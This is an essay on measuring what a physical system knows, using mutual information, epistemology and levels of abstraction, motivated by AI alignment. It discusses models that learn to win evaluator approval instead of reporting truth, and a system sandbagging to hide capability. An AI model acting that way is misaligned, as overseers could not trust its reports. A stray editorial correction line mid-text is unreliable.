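# Knowledge as a matter of degree: what a system knows about a domain at a chosen level of abstraction

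## The problem: what does it mean for a physical system to know something?

Philosophers usually discuss knowledge as a relation between a person and a fact, as when someone knows that it is raining. People also say that animals and computers know things. These are physical systems whose states reflect their surroundings, but the same is true of rocks to some extent. What it takes for a physical system to know something is a question partly for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and partly for information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another. One answer is that knowledge is relative to a level of abstraction, meaning a choice of which differences between states to ignore.

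In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) supposes that someone points to a region inside a physically closed system and says that knowledge is accumulating there. He asks what this claim would mean in physical terms and how anyone could test it. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), gives several examples of such systems, including a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, and a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The tester isn't told where the agents are, if there are any, or how they encode what they store. Flint therefore wants a definition that does not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, though he does not ask for a practical detector. The definition should also cover every entity that exerts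 goal-directed influence over the future.

The motive is still practical. Machine learning produces systems by large-scale search, and the people who run the search often understand little about how those systems work inside. Suppose one such system controls a robot vacuum cleaner, and the vacuum has somehow built a sophisticated model of human psychology. Flint would want to know this, and might switch the vacuum off even if it had not yet acted on the model. He would worry less if the vacuum had only recorded some videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to build such a model. A useful definition of knowledge should distinguish between these two cases.

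Asking a machine what it knows may not reveal what it knows. The case that troubles Flint most is a system that has worked out how its trainers evaluate it and picks its outputs to win their approval. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that supports this worry. In one of its examples, a system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. If every verdict during training is right, a system that reports whether the code is correct earns exactly the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only after training, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. A training method that does not favour one equally capable system over another may produce either one, so feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest answers. The theorem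 does not show that dishonesty is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals, but using those methods requires some idea of what knowledge would look like there.

### Truth, belief and good grounds

Philosophers usually start from the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, on which a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election, because she lost. A man who feels sure, for no particular reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Most epistemologists accept each condition as necessary, but few think the three together are enough. In an example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, people looking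 for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was reasonable, but it was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963, and no revised analysis has gained wide acceptance since.

For Flint's container the difficulty comes earlier, at the belief condition. One can find out what a person believes by asking or by watching what the person does, but in an arbitrary region of matter one would first have to find the beliefs, and a complete list of particle positions doesn't identify them. Weakening the analysis of knowledge doesn't help much. Some epistemologists recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief: a teacher may count how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria without asking for their reasons. But one would still have to find the beliefs.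 Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, has the same problem, because even though a camera might well be reliable, one would still have to say what it believes.

Researchers have made some progress on this problem with language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for chronic kidney disease. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models' answers were much less consistent with one another. Daniel Herrmann and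 Benjamin Levinstein require more than a verbal report before attributing belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists their conditions as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Work of this kind may well settle whether a language model has beliefs, at least in the sense that attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does, but it does not apply to the container. Smolin and Wilder's test needs a system that will respond to many prompts, which a rock will not do and a vacuum cleaner can hardly do, and a deceptive system could tailor its responses to the test. Flint leaves belief aside and looks for a correspondence between the state of a region and the state of the world around it.

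### Entropy and mutual information

A system can correspond to a domain without resembling it. A paper map looks something like the coast, but the same map stored in computer memory does not. Resemblance, the crudest kind of correspondence, therefore can't serve as a general test. Information theory offers a measure that doesn't depend on how the map looks.

It begins with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), then its entropy in bits is

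H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values. Let the shipping container have eight bays, numbered from front to back, and let an object stand in any one of them with equal probability. The entropy of its position is 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions that it takes to find the object if each question halves the remaining bays. An object that always stands in bay 5 has a position with zero entropy, since there is nothing to find out.

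Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If the two variables are independent, the entropy of the pair equals the sum of the separate entropies, so the mutual information is zero.

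If a computer with a camera in the container finds the object and writes the number of its bay in memory, the position and the record each have an entropy of 3 bits. The pair also has an entropy of 3 bits, because each bay corresponds to exactly one record, so the mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. A program that records only "front half" or "back half" gets 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 bit. If that program also makes a random mistake one time in ten, the entropy of the pair rises to about 3.47 bits and the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits, little more than half of what it would be without mistakes.

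One theorem about this quantity matters a good deal for what follows. Suppose that a second program reads the record Y and computes some result Z from it, with no other access to the object. The data processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing a record cannot add information about its source. The proof consists in counting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

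I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. It is zero because the program had only Y to work from. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. In the container, a program can turn the bay number into "front half", which loses two bits, and no program can then recover the bay number from "front half". Renumbering the bays according to a secret list loses no information, since anyone with the list can undo it.

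This is a problem for the vacuum cleaner example. If the vacuum built its model of human psychology only from its own video footage, the model contains at most as much information about the household as the footage did, and very probably less. Yet Flint is alarmed by the model rather than the footage. An increase in mutual information with people therefore cannot be what turns footage into an understanding of them. The inequality does not apply in this simple form if the manufacturer had already put knowledge about people into the software, because the footage is then not the only source.

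Entropy and mutual information are properties of a probability distribution, not of a single state of affairs. One photograph of the container, with the object in bay 5 and a "5" in the computer's memory, is no evidence of mutual information, because a computer that always writes "5" would have produced the same picture. Measuring mutual information requires setting the container up many times, with the object in different places, and checking whether the memory changes along with the object. The tester can do this without understanding the code. *Tractatus Quanticus* (Covoni and Rovelli, 2025), a set of numbered propositions on quantum physics and knowledge, distinguishes knowing *that* B knows about A, which is knowledge of a correlation, from knowing *what* B knows about A. Repeated runs can establish that B knows about A without establishing what it knows.

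The choice of runs also affects the result. If the tester leaves the object in bay 5 every time, even the best camera will score zero bits.

Chloe Thompson, in a comment on Flint's post, proposed a version that applies to single objects and doesn't need many runs, K(x) − K(x|r). K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the fact x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the state r of the region as an input. With this measure, someone could examine one inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription got there. A map would also count as having knowledge if a dot drawn at random happened to fall in the right place. Thompson accepted this result, though a reader persuaded by Dharmottara's mirage example may not. On reflection, Thompson saw two problems with the measure. It ignores how long it takes to extract the fact, and its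 average over many cases is close to ordinary mutual information anyway.

### The computer's case and the rock

Mutual information at first works well as a test for knowledge in the container example. Over many runs, the computer's memory comes to share 3 bits of information with the object's position. A tester could discover this from the machine's physical configuration alone, without realising that it was a computer.

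The problem Flint found is that photons bouncing off the object strike everything in its line of sight, including both the camera and the metal case around the computer. A photon that hits the case may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. If the object is in another bay, the photons arrive in a different pattern, so across many runs the microscopic state of the case will vary with the object's position, much as the memory does. If knowledge were simply mutual information, the case would know where the object is.

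Flint also gives the example on a larger scale. Photons that have bounced off the Earth constantly strike a rock in orbit around it, and each can leave a subatomic imprint on the rock's surface. The rock acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs, but hardly anyone would say that it knows about them.

Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, objected that how much information the case holds depends on what one assumes about everything else that disturbs it. He compared this to the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message A with an equally long string of random bits B to give a coded text C. The mutual information between C and A is exactly zero for someone who doesn't have B, but someone who has both B and C can read the whole message. Heat and stray light from other objects could act like B. If they vary from run to run and nobody tracks them, they will blur the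 imprint on the case.

The objection is good, and it should make people cautious about phrases like "enormous mutual information". It may or may not save the definition, because the answer could depend on the physics of the particular container.

(Correction: please delete the last sentence above, which begins "I doubt"; it is garbled and in the first person. The paragraph continues as follows.)

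This does not quite save the definition, though. A one-time pad hides its message completely only because the key is perfectly random and independent of the message. Ordinary noise seldom hides an imprint so completely, because weak correlations in very many atoms can add up to a strong one. And in a container with little enough noise for the imprint to survive, it would still be odd to say that the case knew where the object was.

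Some physicists would accept much of the conclusion. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, Rovelli (2024) argues that knowledge is a physical phenomenon, "a peculiar form of correlation", and Covoni and Rovelli hold that it rests on the information that variables of the knower carry about variables of the known. They extend the notion of a perspective to every physical system, with or without a mind. But the memory, the case and the rock all have correlations with their surroundings, so we still need to specify which correlations count as knowledge.

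### Knowledge relative to a level

A commenter on Flint's post, duck_master, did not accept the rock as a counterexample. On this view, mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge about the world, but what an object knows depends on the level of abstraction at which one considers it. Someone who could examine the rock as a quantum object for long enough would learn about human affairs from the imprints on its surface, and duck_master counts that information as knowledge the rock has as a quantum object. Someone who could examine it only as a macroscopic object would learn roughly what chemicals it consists of and where its largest fractures run, but nothing about humans, so the rock as a macroscopic object has no knowledge of them.

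A toy rock illustrates the proposal. The rock is either grey or brown, and one of its electrons is either excited or not, so it has four possible states. The electron is excited exactly when a certain lamp on Earth is on. The lamp is on half the time, and the rock's colour is independent of the lamp. A description that distinguishes all four states shares 1 bit of information with the lamp, while one that mentions only the colour shares none. Because the coarser description can be computed from the finer one, the data processing inequality guarantees that it never shares more information with the lamp.

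The proposal also explains why the memory and the case seem so different. A tester can read the memory at a level that ignores individual electrons, but the imprint on the case disappears at that level. Covoni and Rovelli make the related point that, in physics generally, one system can interact with another in many ways, so the second has different layers of description relative to the first.

Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent under such a definition. duck_master replied that knowledge as a whole cannot be absent, but knowledge of a particular fact can be, if the object bears no relation to that fact. TAG then asked whether rocks have non-zero knowledge, and nobody in the thread answered. The answer consistent with the definition is yes, and whether that is a serious problem depends on what one wants to use the word "knowledge" for.

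Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that he could apply to the vacuum cleaner. He granted that one could extract knowledge of human affairs from the quantum structure of the rock, but he wanted to define something narrower, information that is ready for action. Videos of people contain information, but it isn't ready for action in the way that a working model of their psychology is. duck_master had suggested testing for more abstract knowledge by looking at the bets a system is willing to make. Flint would not rely on this test, since a deceptive system might lose money now in order to seem less intelligent than it is. He hoped for a definition that would let him look directly at the system's internals, but admitted that this might be impossible.

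duck_master then suggested that knowledge is actionable when the system represents the fact simply enough for an agent to act on it without much difficulty. Flint doubted that simplicity could be the whole story. Marks on a piece of wood that record the path of the moon over many nights are a very simple representation, but they do not equip anyone to act as a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook exists only as a more complicated computer file. His own further attempts, which appealed to digital abstraction layers and to effects on action, ran into a device that records everything and a map that sinks with its ship.

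One objection is that making knowledge relative to a level makes it a matter of taste. In the same discussion, Chris Leong argued that talk of knowledge always requires an interpretative frame. Flint asked in return whether there was no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact that bears deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode. The level-relative proposal can allow for such a difference. Once someone has fixed how finely to describe the two objects, which facts are in question and over what range of possible worlds those facts vary, the mutual information is objective. At the level of visible marks, the artefact has plenty and the rock has almost none. But the proposal does not yet give a reason to choose that level over the level of electrons, where the rock also carries a great deal of information.

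## Whether knowledge comes in degrees

Mutual information comes in amounts, such as the 3 bits that the computer's memory shared with the object's position in the shipping container. But most epistemologists are absolutists about knowledge, who hold that a person either knows a given proposition or does not. Gradualists hold that one person can know a proposition better than another person does, or know it better this year than last. The dispute is about propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is so. Hardly anyone denies that people can know a city or a subject more or less well.

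The philosopher Fred Dretske compared knowing a fact to being pregnant. If two people know that today is Friday, he thought, it makes no sense to say that one knows it better. *Know-How and Gradability* (Pavese, 2017) quotes a similar point from Gilbert Ryle. A boy who knows some of England's counties has partial knowledge of them, but he can't have partial knowledge that Sussex is an English county.

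Absolutists accept that evidence can be better or worse. They usually say that a true belief becomes knowledge once the person has enough justification for it, and that further evidence improves the person's position without improving the knowledge. Hetherington (2005), in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*, objects that this only describes what knowledge is like if absolutism is true, and gives no reason to believe that absolutism is true. Absolutists have looked for a reason in the way people use the word "know".

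### "Know", "tall" and "regret"

In *Knowledge Ascriptions and Gradability*, Stanley (2005) argues that "know" is unlike words for things that come in degrees. One tower can be taller than another, and a man can regret one decision more than another, but nobody says that Hannah very much knows that the bank is open, or that she knows it more than Frank does.

Blome-Tillmann's *Gradability and Knowledge* explains why it might matter that speakers generally don't grade "know" when it takes a that-clause. On a common analysis in linguistics, "flat" is linked to a scale of flatness, and a field counts as flat if it reaches a minimum set by the context. Speakers use the same scale when they say "very flat" or "flatter". If "know" were linked to a scale of epistemic strength, one would expect speakers to use that scale in comparisons too. Grammar does not seem to prevent this, because "regret"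 also takes a that-clause and implies that the clause is true, yet people say that they very much regret that they left.

Stanley mainly argued against contextualism, the view that whether "she knows" is true depends on the context in which someone says it. Some contextualists had modelled "know" on "flat". Blome-Tillmann concedes that this model fails and prefers David Lewis's. On Lewis's model, a person knows a proposition if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those properly ignored in the context. This model has no scale, so contextualism does not require gradualism.

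Stanley also asked non-philosophers about sentences such as "Sean knows that Obama is President better than Meredith does", and they found them unacceptable. *Graded Propositional Knowledge*, a post on the Brains Blog, agrees that the sentences are unnatural but denies that they are evidence against gradualism. Dutant (2007), in *The Limited Gradability of "knows"*, suggests that the example is the problem, because very little, not even a job in the White House, could improve someone's knowledge of who the president is. But twenty years of coaching women's basketball might well improve someone's knowledge that the sport has come a long way, and Dutant found a newspaper report that a coach knew this better than her players. Another report said that one man in baseball knew something "even better" than another, which implies that both knew it.

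Dutant concludes that "know that" goes with "well" and "better" but hardly ever with "much" or "a lot". One can say that Hannah knows very well that Bush is president, but not that she knows it a lot. Stanley treats "very well" as mere emphasis, like "very much" in "2 is very much an even number". Dutant replies that "very well" can't be used for emphasis in this way, since no one says that 2 is very well an even number.

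Dutant does not take this as support for gradualism. A thesis can be half written or completely written, but a well-written thesis is not more than completely written, because "well" introduces a second scale, which measures the quality of the writing. Dutant thinks that "know well" works in the same way and that its second scale measures evidence, so someone knows a proposition better if they can derive it from more of the other things they know. An astronomer who knows the solar system's size fairly exactly has many ways to derive that it is big, and so knows very well that it is big. A layman with only one way to derive it still knows it, so an absolutist can accept this account.

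Kavaz (2023), in *Degrees of Knowledge*, complains that most of the linguistic arguments rest on English. In Turkish, saying that you know better than I do that she is a nice person is natural, and speakers also say "you know it wrong" to someone who is mistaken. The complaint is fair against Stanley's examples. It is weaker against Dutant, who accepts comparisons with "better" and takes them to be about evidence. Taken literally, "you know it wrong" suggests that people can know things that aren't true, which is a different claim from gradualism.

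### Knowing in part how to do something

People say that someone knows in part how to fix a sink. Ryle thought that knowing how to do something comes in degrees and propositional knowledge doesn't, and inferred that know-how is not a kind of propositional knowledge. Pavese argues that it is, and so has to explain what "in part" means without appealing to degrees of knowledge.

Phrases such as "in part" and "for the most part" often indicate only how many. "Karen's PhD students have for the most part found a job" means that most of the students have found one, not that each has largely done so. Similarly, someone who knows in part who came to a party knows of some particular guests that they came. Each of these pieces of knowledge can be all-or-nothing.

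Counting whole answers doesn't work for recipes, though. In Pavese's example, Gianni knows one way to make tagliatelle al ragù and tries to teach it to John, who learns to knead the pasta but not to make the sauce. John knows in part how to make the dish, but he knows no complete way of making it, so there is nothing to count. Pavese solves this by letting answers have parts, so that John knows part of an answer and knows that part absolutely.

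The parts of an answer depend on the question. Suppose a philosophy department has moved to 106 Somerset Street. Bob may know in part where it has moved, for example if he has learned only the street number. But it sounds wrong to say that he knows in part *whether* it has moved to 106 Somerset Street. The same proposition settles both questions, so Pavese distinguishes their answers by treating each as a pair of the proposition and the question it settles.

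Pavese's account shows that talk of partial knowledge is compatible with absolutism, but not that absolutism is true. Its more useful result for measuring knowledge is that one can't say how much of an answer someone has without specifying the question.

### Hetherington's surgeon

Hetherington's case for gradualism starts from how-knowledge, his term for knowing how it is that something is so, and relies little on ordinary speech. Most people know that they have two hands and know something about how it is that they have them, but a surgeon knows much more about the tendons and veins. How-knowledge therefore comes in degrees, which depend on how many aspects of the fact a person knows.

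Hetherington concludes that knowing a fact simply is having some degree of how-knowledge of it, because each entails the other. Anyone who knows that she has hands has at least minimal how-knowledge of them, because the fact that she has hands is one aspect of how it is that she has them. And anyone who has some how-knowledge of her hands knows that she has them. If Hetherington studied anatomy for ten years, his how-knowledge would improve, and so, he argues, would his knowledge that he has hands.

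Hetherington calls the smallest degree minimal knowledge. A child who has learned by rote from a reliable source that the Earth orbits the Sun, and who knows nothing else about the matter, has minimal knowledge of it. Hetherington measures improvement by how far a person has moved beyond this starting point, not by how far they are from knowing everything about the fact. There may be infinitely many aspects to know, in which case nobody could know them all.

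The weak step in the argument is the inference that if two conditions entail each other and one comes in degrees, the other does too. Someone is a parent if and only if she has at least one child, and the number of children can vary. But a mother of four isn't a parent to a higher degree than a mother of one. An absolutist can likewise say that the surgeon knows that she has hands to the same degree as everyone else, and also knows many other propositions about hands. Hetherington would reply that his view is simpler, since it treats knowing that something is the case in the same way as knowing who or knowing why, which people already agree can be more or less developed. That is a reason to favor his view, but an absolutist can still reject it.

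### The argument from components

A more common argument for gradualism starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Pallagrosi gives a version in *Knowledge Comes in Degrees*. Its premises are that justification is a necessary constituent of knowledge and that justification comes in degrees. A person can gain more evidence of the same kind, as when a second witness confirms what the first said, or evidence of a stronger kind, perhaps by going to look. Pallagrosi concludes that knowledge comes in degrees too, "at least derivatively", because one of its constituents does.

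The conclusion needs the further premise that if a constituent of something comes in degrees, the whole does too. Lai (2023), in *Epistemic Gradualism's Argument from Components*, argues that this inference fails, even though he is a gradualist. In an exam, for example, marks come in degrees and passing consists in getting enough of them, but a candidate with 90 marks has not passed to a higher degree than one with 60. Knowledge could be like a pass, with justification in place of marks. Pallagrosi's word "derivatively" doesn't help much, since an absolutist already agrees that the justification varies.

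In *Epistemic Gradualism Versus Epistemic Absolutism*, Lai (2021) thinks that the argument overlooks the boundary between knowing and not knowing, and proposes that the two sides should argue about whether there is a threshold there. Kavaz illustrates the difference between threshold and spectrum concepts with obesity and the colour red. Medical obesity is a threshold concept, because doctors set a cut-off and anyone below it, however close, is not obese. Red is a spectrum concept, because no point on the spectrum marks where red begins and some shades are better examples of it than others. Lai holds that knowledge is a spectrum concept, like red.

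By this division, Hetherington is closer to the absolutists than he first appears, because he accepts a cut-off between knowledge and its absence and finds degrees only above it. Lai wants degrees at the boundary as well. Lai's version makes the disagreement clearer but changes the subject somewhat. Someone could admit that knowledge doesn't begin at an exact amount of evidence and still hold that two people whose evidence is clearly sufficient know the fact equally.

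### Number, precision, confidence and grounds

People can differ in how many questions about a domain they can answer, how precise their answers are, how confident they are in those answers, and how good their grounds for them are. Much of what people mean when they say that one person knows more than another has nothing to do with the dispute over whether knowledge comes in degrees.

An absolutist can accept differences in the number of propositions known. The boy who learns another county knows one more proposition, and he knows it absolutely. Pallagrosi, who rejects absolutism, agrees that it allows comparisons between finite sets of known facts.

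Differences in precision work similarly. Suppose Ellen knows that Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, while Frank knows only that he was born in 1879. Ellen knows some propositions that Frank doesn't, such as that Einstein was born in March. Both know the year, but an absolutist will say that neither knows it better than the other. If Frank looks up the date, he will learn something new, but his knowledge of the year need not change. Hetherington might count the day as a further aspect of how it is that Einstein was born in 1879, and so credit Ellen with better knowledge of the year. The absolutist describes the same difference by listing the propositions each of them knows.

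Confidence is a feature of belief. In an example from Kavaz, someone says they know that public transport in Vienna runs until 23.30, but becomes less sure when another person needs to catch a bus at 23.15, even though their evidence about the timetable has not changed. Confidence can also exceed what the evidence supports, as with the man who feels sure that a coin will land tails. An absolutist may hold that knowledge requires a certain level of confidence, but will deny that more confidence makes the knowledge better.

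That leaves grounds, about which absolutists and gradualists do disagree. Dutant describes a case in which the person with better grounds has the less precise answer. Ann knows that Smith owns a Ford because she once saw him at the wheel of one. Bob has heard from many highly reliable people that Smith owns a car, but none of them mentioned the make. Dutant's intuition is that Bob knows better than Ann whether Smith owns a car. He suspects that such intuitions depend on which answers people are interested in. This seems right, since someone who wanted to order spare parts would ask Ann.

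Mutual information does not keep precision and reliability apart. The program that writes "front half" or "back half" without mistakes shares 1 bit with the object's position. Now take a program that writes the full bay number but gets it wrong about 37 per cent of the time, choosing each of the seven wrong bays equally often. It shares

3 − H(0.37) − 0.37 × log₂ 7 ≈ 1 bit

with the position as well, where H(0.37) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.37. If these programs have knowledge at all, an absolutist would probably say that the first one knows which half of the container the object is in, and that the second one doesn't know which bay it is in, because it is wrong too often. The number of bits is the same in both cases.

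### A domain as a set of questions

A definition of knowledge of a domain doesn't have to settle whether knowledge of a single proposition comes in degrees. It does have to specify what there is to know, and Pavese's work on partial answers suggests that this should be a set of questions.

In a standard approach in linguistics, a question is a partition, which divides all the possibilities into cells that do not overlap. Each cell corresponds to one complete answer. If only Ada and Ben could have come to a party, the question of who came has four cells: both came, only Ada came, only Ben came, or nobody did. Learning that Ada came rules out two cells. Learning that Ben came if Ada did rules out only one, and learning that both came rules out three and so settles the question.

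Let W be the set of all possibilities and let K be the set of possibilities compatible with everything a person knows. A question Q divides W into cells c₁, …, cₙ. The person knows the answer to Q if K lies entirely inside one cell. If K overlaps several cells, the person has at most a partial answer. A domain is a set of questions, {Q₁, …, Qₘ}, and knowledge of the domain is knowledge of their answers. Knowledge of the domain can grow even if a person either knows or doesn't know each proposition.

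The definition gives the right result for Einstein's birthday. For Ellen, Einstein is born on the same day in every possibility in K, so she can answer the questions about both the day and the year. For Frank, the possibilities in K cover all 365 days of a single year, so he can answer only the question about the year.

How to treat unreliable sources is less clear. If a program sometimes writes "front half" when the object is in the back, its record doesn't strictly rule out any bay. One could say the record provides no knowledge, or ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. The second option again raises the question of how much justification is enough, which the definition leaves open.

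### The counting problem

Treanor (2013) argues in *The Measure of Knowledge* that we can't measure how much a person knows by counting the things they know. Almost everyone knows more, and is less ignorant, than they were at the age of ten. But if there are infinitely many truths and a person knows only finitely many of them, the number they don't know is the same infinity at both ages, so counting would imply that nobody ever becomes less ignorant.

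Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one belief. Treanor quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who believes that his dog is in the garden and wonders whether he also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia. Williams compares counting beliefs to counting the drops of water in a bucket. Treanor gives up on counting and appeals to similarity instead.

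Habgood-Coote (2022), in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, still measures knowledge by counting, but counts complete answers to a given question. This handles the dog example fairly well. If the question is whether the dog is in the garden, in the house or somewhere else, someone who knows it is in the garden has ruled out two answers. Knowing that it is not in Siberia adds nothing, because Siberia is not a separate answer.

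But the result still depends on which questions one asks. Suppose that a shopper picks up an apple and can tell that it weighs at least 100 grams and less than 200. Someone asks her whether it weighs under 100 grams, under 110 grams, and so on up to 200 grams. She knows the answers to only the first and last of these 11 questions, so she scores 18 per cent. Then the questioner asks whether the apple weighs under 10 kilograms, under 10.1 kilograms, and so on up to 20 kilograms. She knows the answers to all 101 of these, and her score rises to 103 out of 112, or 92 per cent, although she has learned nothing more about the apple. If the questions between 10 and 20 kilograms went up in steps of one gram instead of 100, her score would be 99.9 per cent.

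Combining these into the single question of how much the apple weighs does not solve the problem, because every additional cell above 10 kilograms is another she can rule out. The count is arbitrary until someone decides which questions belong to the domain and how much each should matter.

Probability provides one way to set the weights. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the apple, the chance that it weighs 10 kilograms or more is one in a thousand, an overestimate. The entropy of the answer to "does it weigh under 10 kilograms?" is only about 0.011 bits. The other heavy-apple questions add very little, since anyone who learns that the apple weighs less than 10 kilograms can work out the answers to all of them. Together, the 101 questions have an entropy of less than 0.02 bits, so the questioner can no longer raise the shopper's score much by adding more of them.

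These weights reflect how uncertain the answers are, but not how much they matter. If the shopper wants to post the apple and the weight limit is 150 grams, she may care much more about whether it exceeds 150 grams than about all the other questions. Hetherington considered a similar adjustment to his own measure, in which the more central aspects of a fact would count for more. He asked whether this weighting would be pragmatic, but did not answer. For a domain such as the weight of an apple, it surely is partly pragmatic, because nothing about the apple makes 150 grams more important than 140.

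## Levels of abstraction, for the system and for the domain

Choosing the questions in a domain means choosing how finely to describe the world. A shopper, for example, can ask about an apple's weight in grams or in kilograms. Measuring what a system knows also requires choosing how finely to describe the system, perhaps by its visible parts or by its individual electrons. The two choices are independent, so a claim about how much a system knows is incomplete until it specifies both.

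### Observables and partitions

In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it represents. For a traffic light in Rome, one observable is the colour, with the values red, amber and green. A level that contains only the colour leaves out the lamp's brightness, its height above the road and how long it has been lit.

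The set of values a feature can take matters as much as the choice of feature. In Oxford, red and amber light up together for part of the cycle, so a description of Oxford's traffic lights needs a fourth value besides red, amber and green. An engineer building a traffic light needs a wavelength, because "red" is not precise enough.

Some combinations of values never occur. For example, the four lights at a crossing are never all green at once if they work properly. Floridi and Sanders therefore add a rule to a level, specifying which combinations are possible. A probability distribution contains the same information and also specifies how often each combination occurs.

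They call a set of levels a gradient of abstractions if it comes with relations that connect the values at one level to the values at another. In a nested gradient, each level is finer than the one before it. Every fine value corresponds to exactly one coarse value, and every coarse value corresponds to at least one fine value. Wavelength and colour form a nested gradient, because each wavelength the lamp can produce falls into one of three bands.

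Under this definition, each level partitions the system's states into groups. If a level contains the observables o₁, …, oₖ, each state s has a list of values, (o₁(s), …, oₖ(s)), and states with identical lists belong to the same group. At a coarser level of a nested gradient, each group consists of whole groups from the finer level. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) also describes abstraction as a grouping that makes similar values indistinguishable, and notes that physicists call a move to larger groups coarse-graining.

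The translation drops names and units. If one researcher records people's heights in feet and another in metres, Floridi and Sanders count these as two different observables, but both researchers divide people into the same groups. Dropping names and units doesn't change the amount of information measured, just as renumbering the container's bays doesn't.

Many pairs of levels are not nested. Floridi and Sanders describe a level for tasting wine, with observables such as acidity and colour, and one for buying it, with observables such as maker, vintage and price. Two bottles can match on everything a buyer records and still taste different, and two bottles from different makers can get the same tasting notes, so neither level is a coarsening of the other.

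A level of abstraction can be set by limits on the system's own ability to tell things apart, rather than by an observer's choice. In a model by Genewein and Braun, a decision-maker faces two tasks and incurs a penalty for the information processing needed to make its action depend on which task it has. One action scores 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. The decision-maker takes the best action for each task when the penalty is small, but when the penalty is large it always takes the third action, and so works at a coarse level where the two tasks are the same.

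Floridi and Sanders apply their method to agency, using a stone as one example. To someone watching with the naked eye from ten metres away for ten seconds, the stone does not respond to its surroundings. Over a day, it absorbs heat from the sun and releases it at night, and over a much longer period it erodes. They conclude that we cannot say whether something is interactive until we fix a level of abstraction. The same method can be applied to knowledge, but it then needs a level for the facts as well as one for the system.

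### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, used a similar phrase for a different idea. Computer scientists describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to programs that process symbols. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program, where an observer describes the system as an agent with a body, goals and knowledge. Its main law is the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. People reason this way when they say that a friend will fix the car because he knows about cars, without needing to know how his brain stores that knowledge.

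Newell insisted that the levels of a computer are "not simply levels of abstraction". One can describe any object by its mass alone, but one cannot describe an arbitrary electronic circuit as a logic circuit, however much detail one ignores. On Newell's view, whether a system has a knowledge level is therefore a fact about the system, and he was unsure in what sense anything without rationality could have knowledge. By contrast, one can apply a partition to any system with states, including a rock.

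Knowledge in Newell's sense is also not located in any physical structure. A good chess player who looks at a position can work out whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so if the bishop moved, and so on without obvious limit. No finite list in the player's head contains all the answers. Newell concluded that an observer can only generate this knowledge as needed, by working out what follows from the position. Gaines, in *Knowledge Level Modeling of Agents, Organizations and Technologies*, interprets Newell's knowledge as a variable that a modeller attributes to an agent to account for its behaviour. Gaines also warns that successfully predicting a black box places very few constraints on what is inside it.

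That makes Newell's definition a poor fit for Flint's robot vacuum cleaner, which may have a model of human psychology that it has not yet used. An observer who has only seen it clean floors has no reason to ascribe this knowledge to it, though Newell could agree that the vacuum knows something about people, since he thought of knowledge as a potential for action. Newell also called the knowledge level radically incomplete, because even complete information about an agent's knowledge and goals may not settle what it will do. His example is a short story in which a princess knows that one door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival, and has to signal to her lover which to open.

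Coarse-graining and Newell's knowledge level can still describe the same machine. The knowledge level is useful for predicting what an agent will do from its goals and what it can find out. The measures below apply even to a system with no goals, provided someone can specify its possible states and how they vary with the world.

### The amount known and the share known

Let M be the state of the system and W the state of the world, with a joint probability distribution over the two. Let g be a function that assigns each state of the system to a group, and f a function that assigns each state of the world to a group. Then g is the system level and f is the domain level. The amount that the system knows about the domain, at these levels, is

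I(g(M); f(W)),

and the share that it knows is

I(g(M); f(W)) / H(f(W)).

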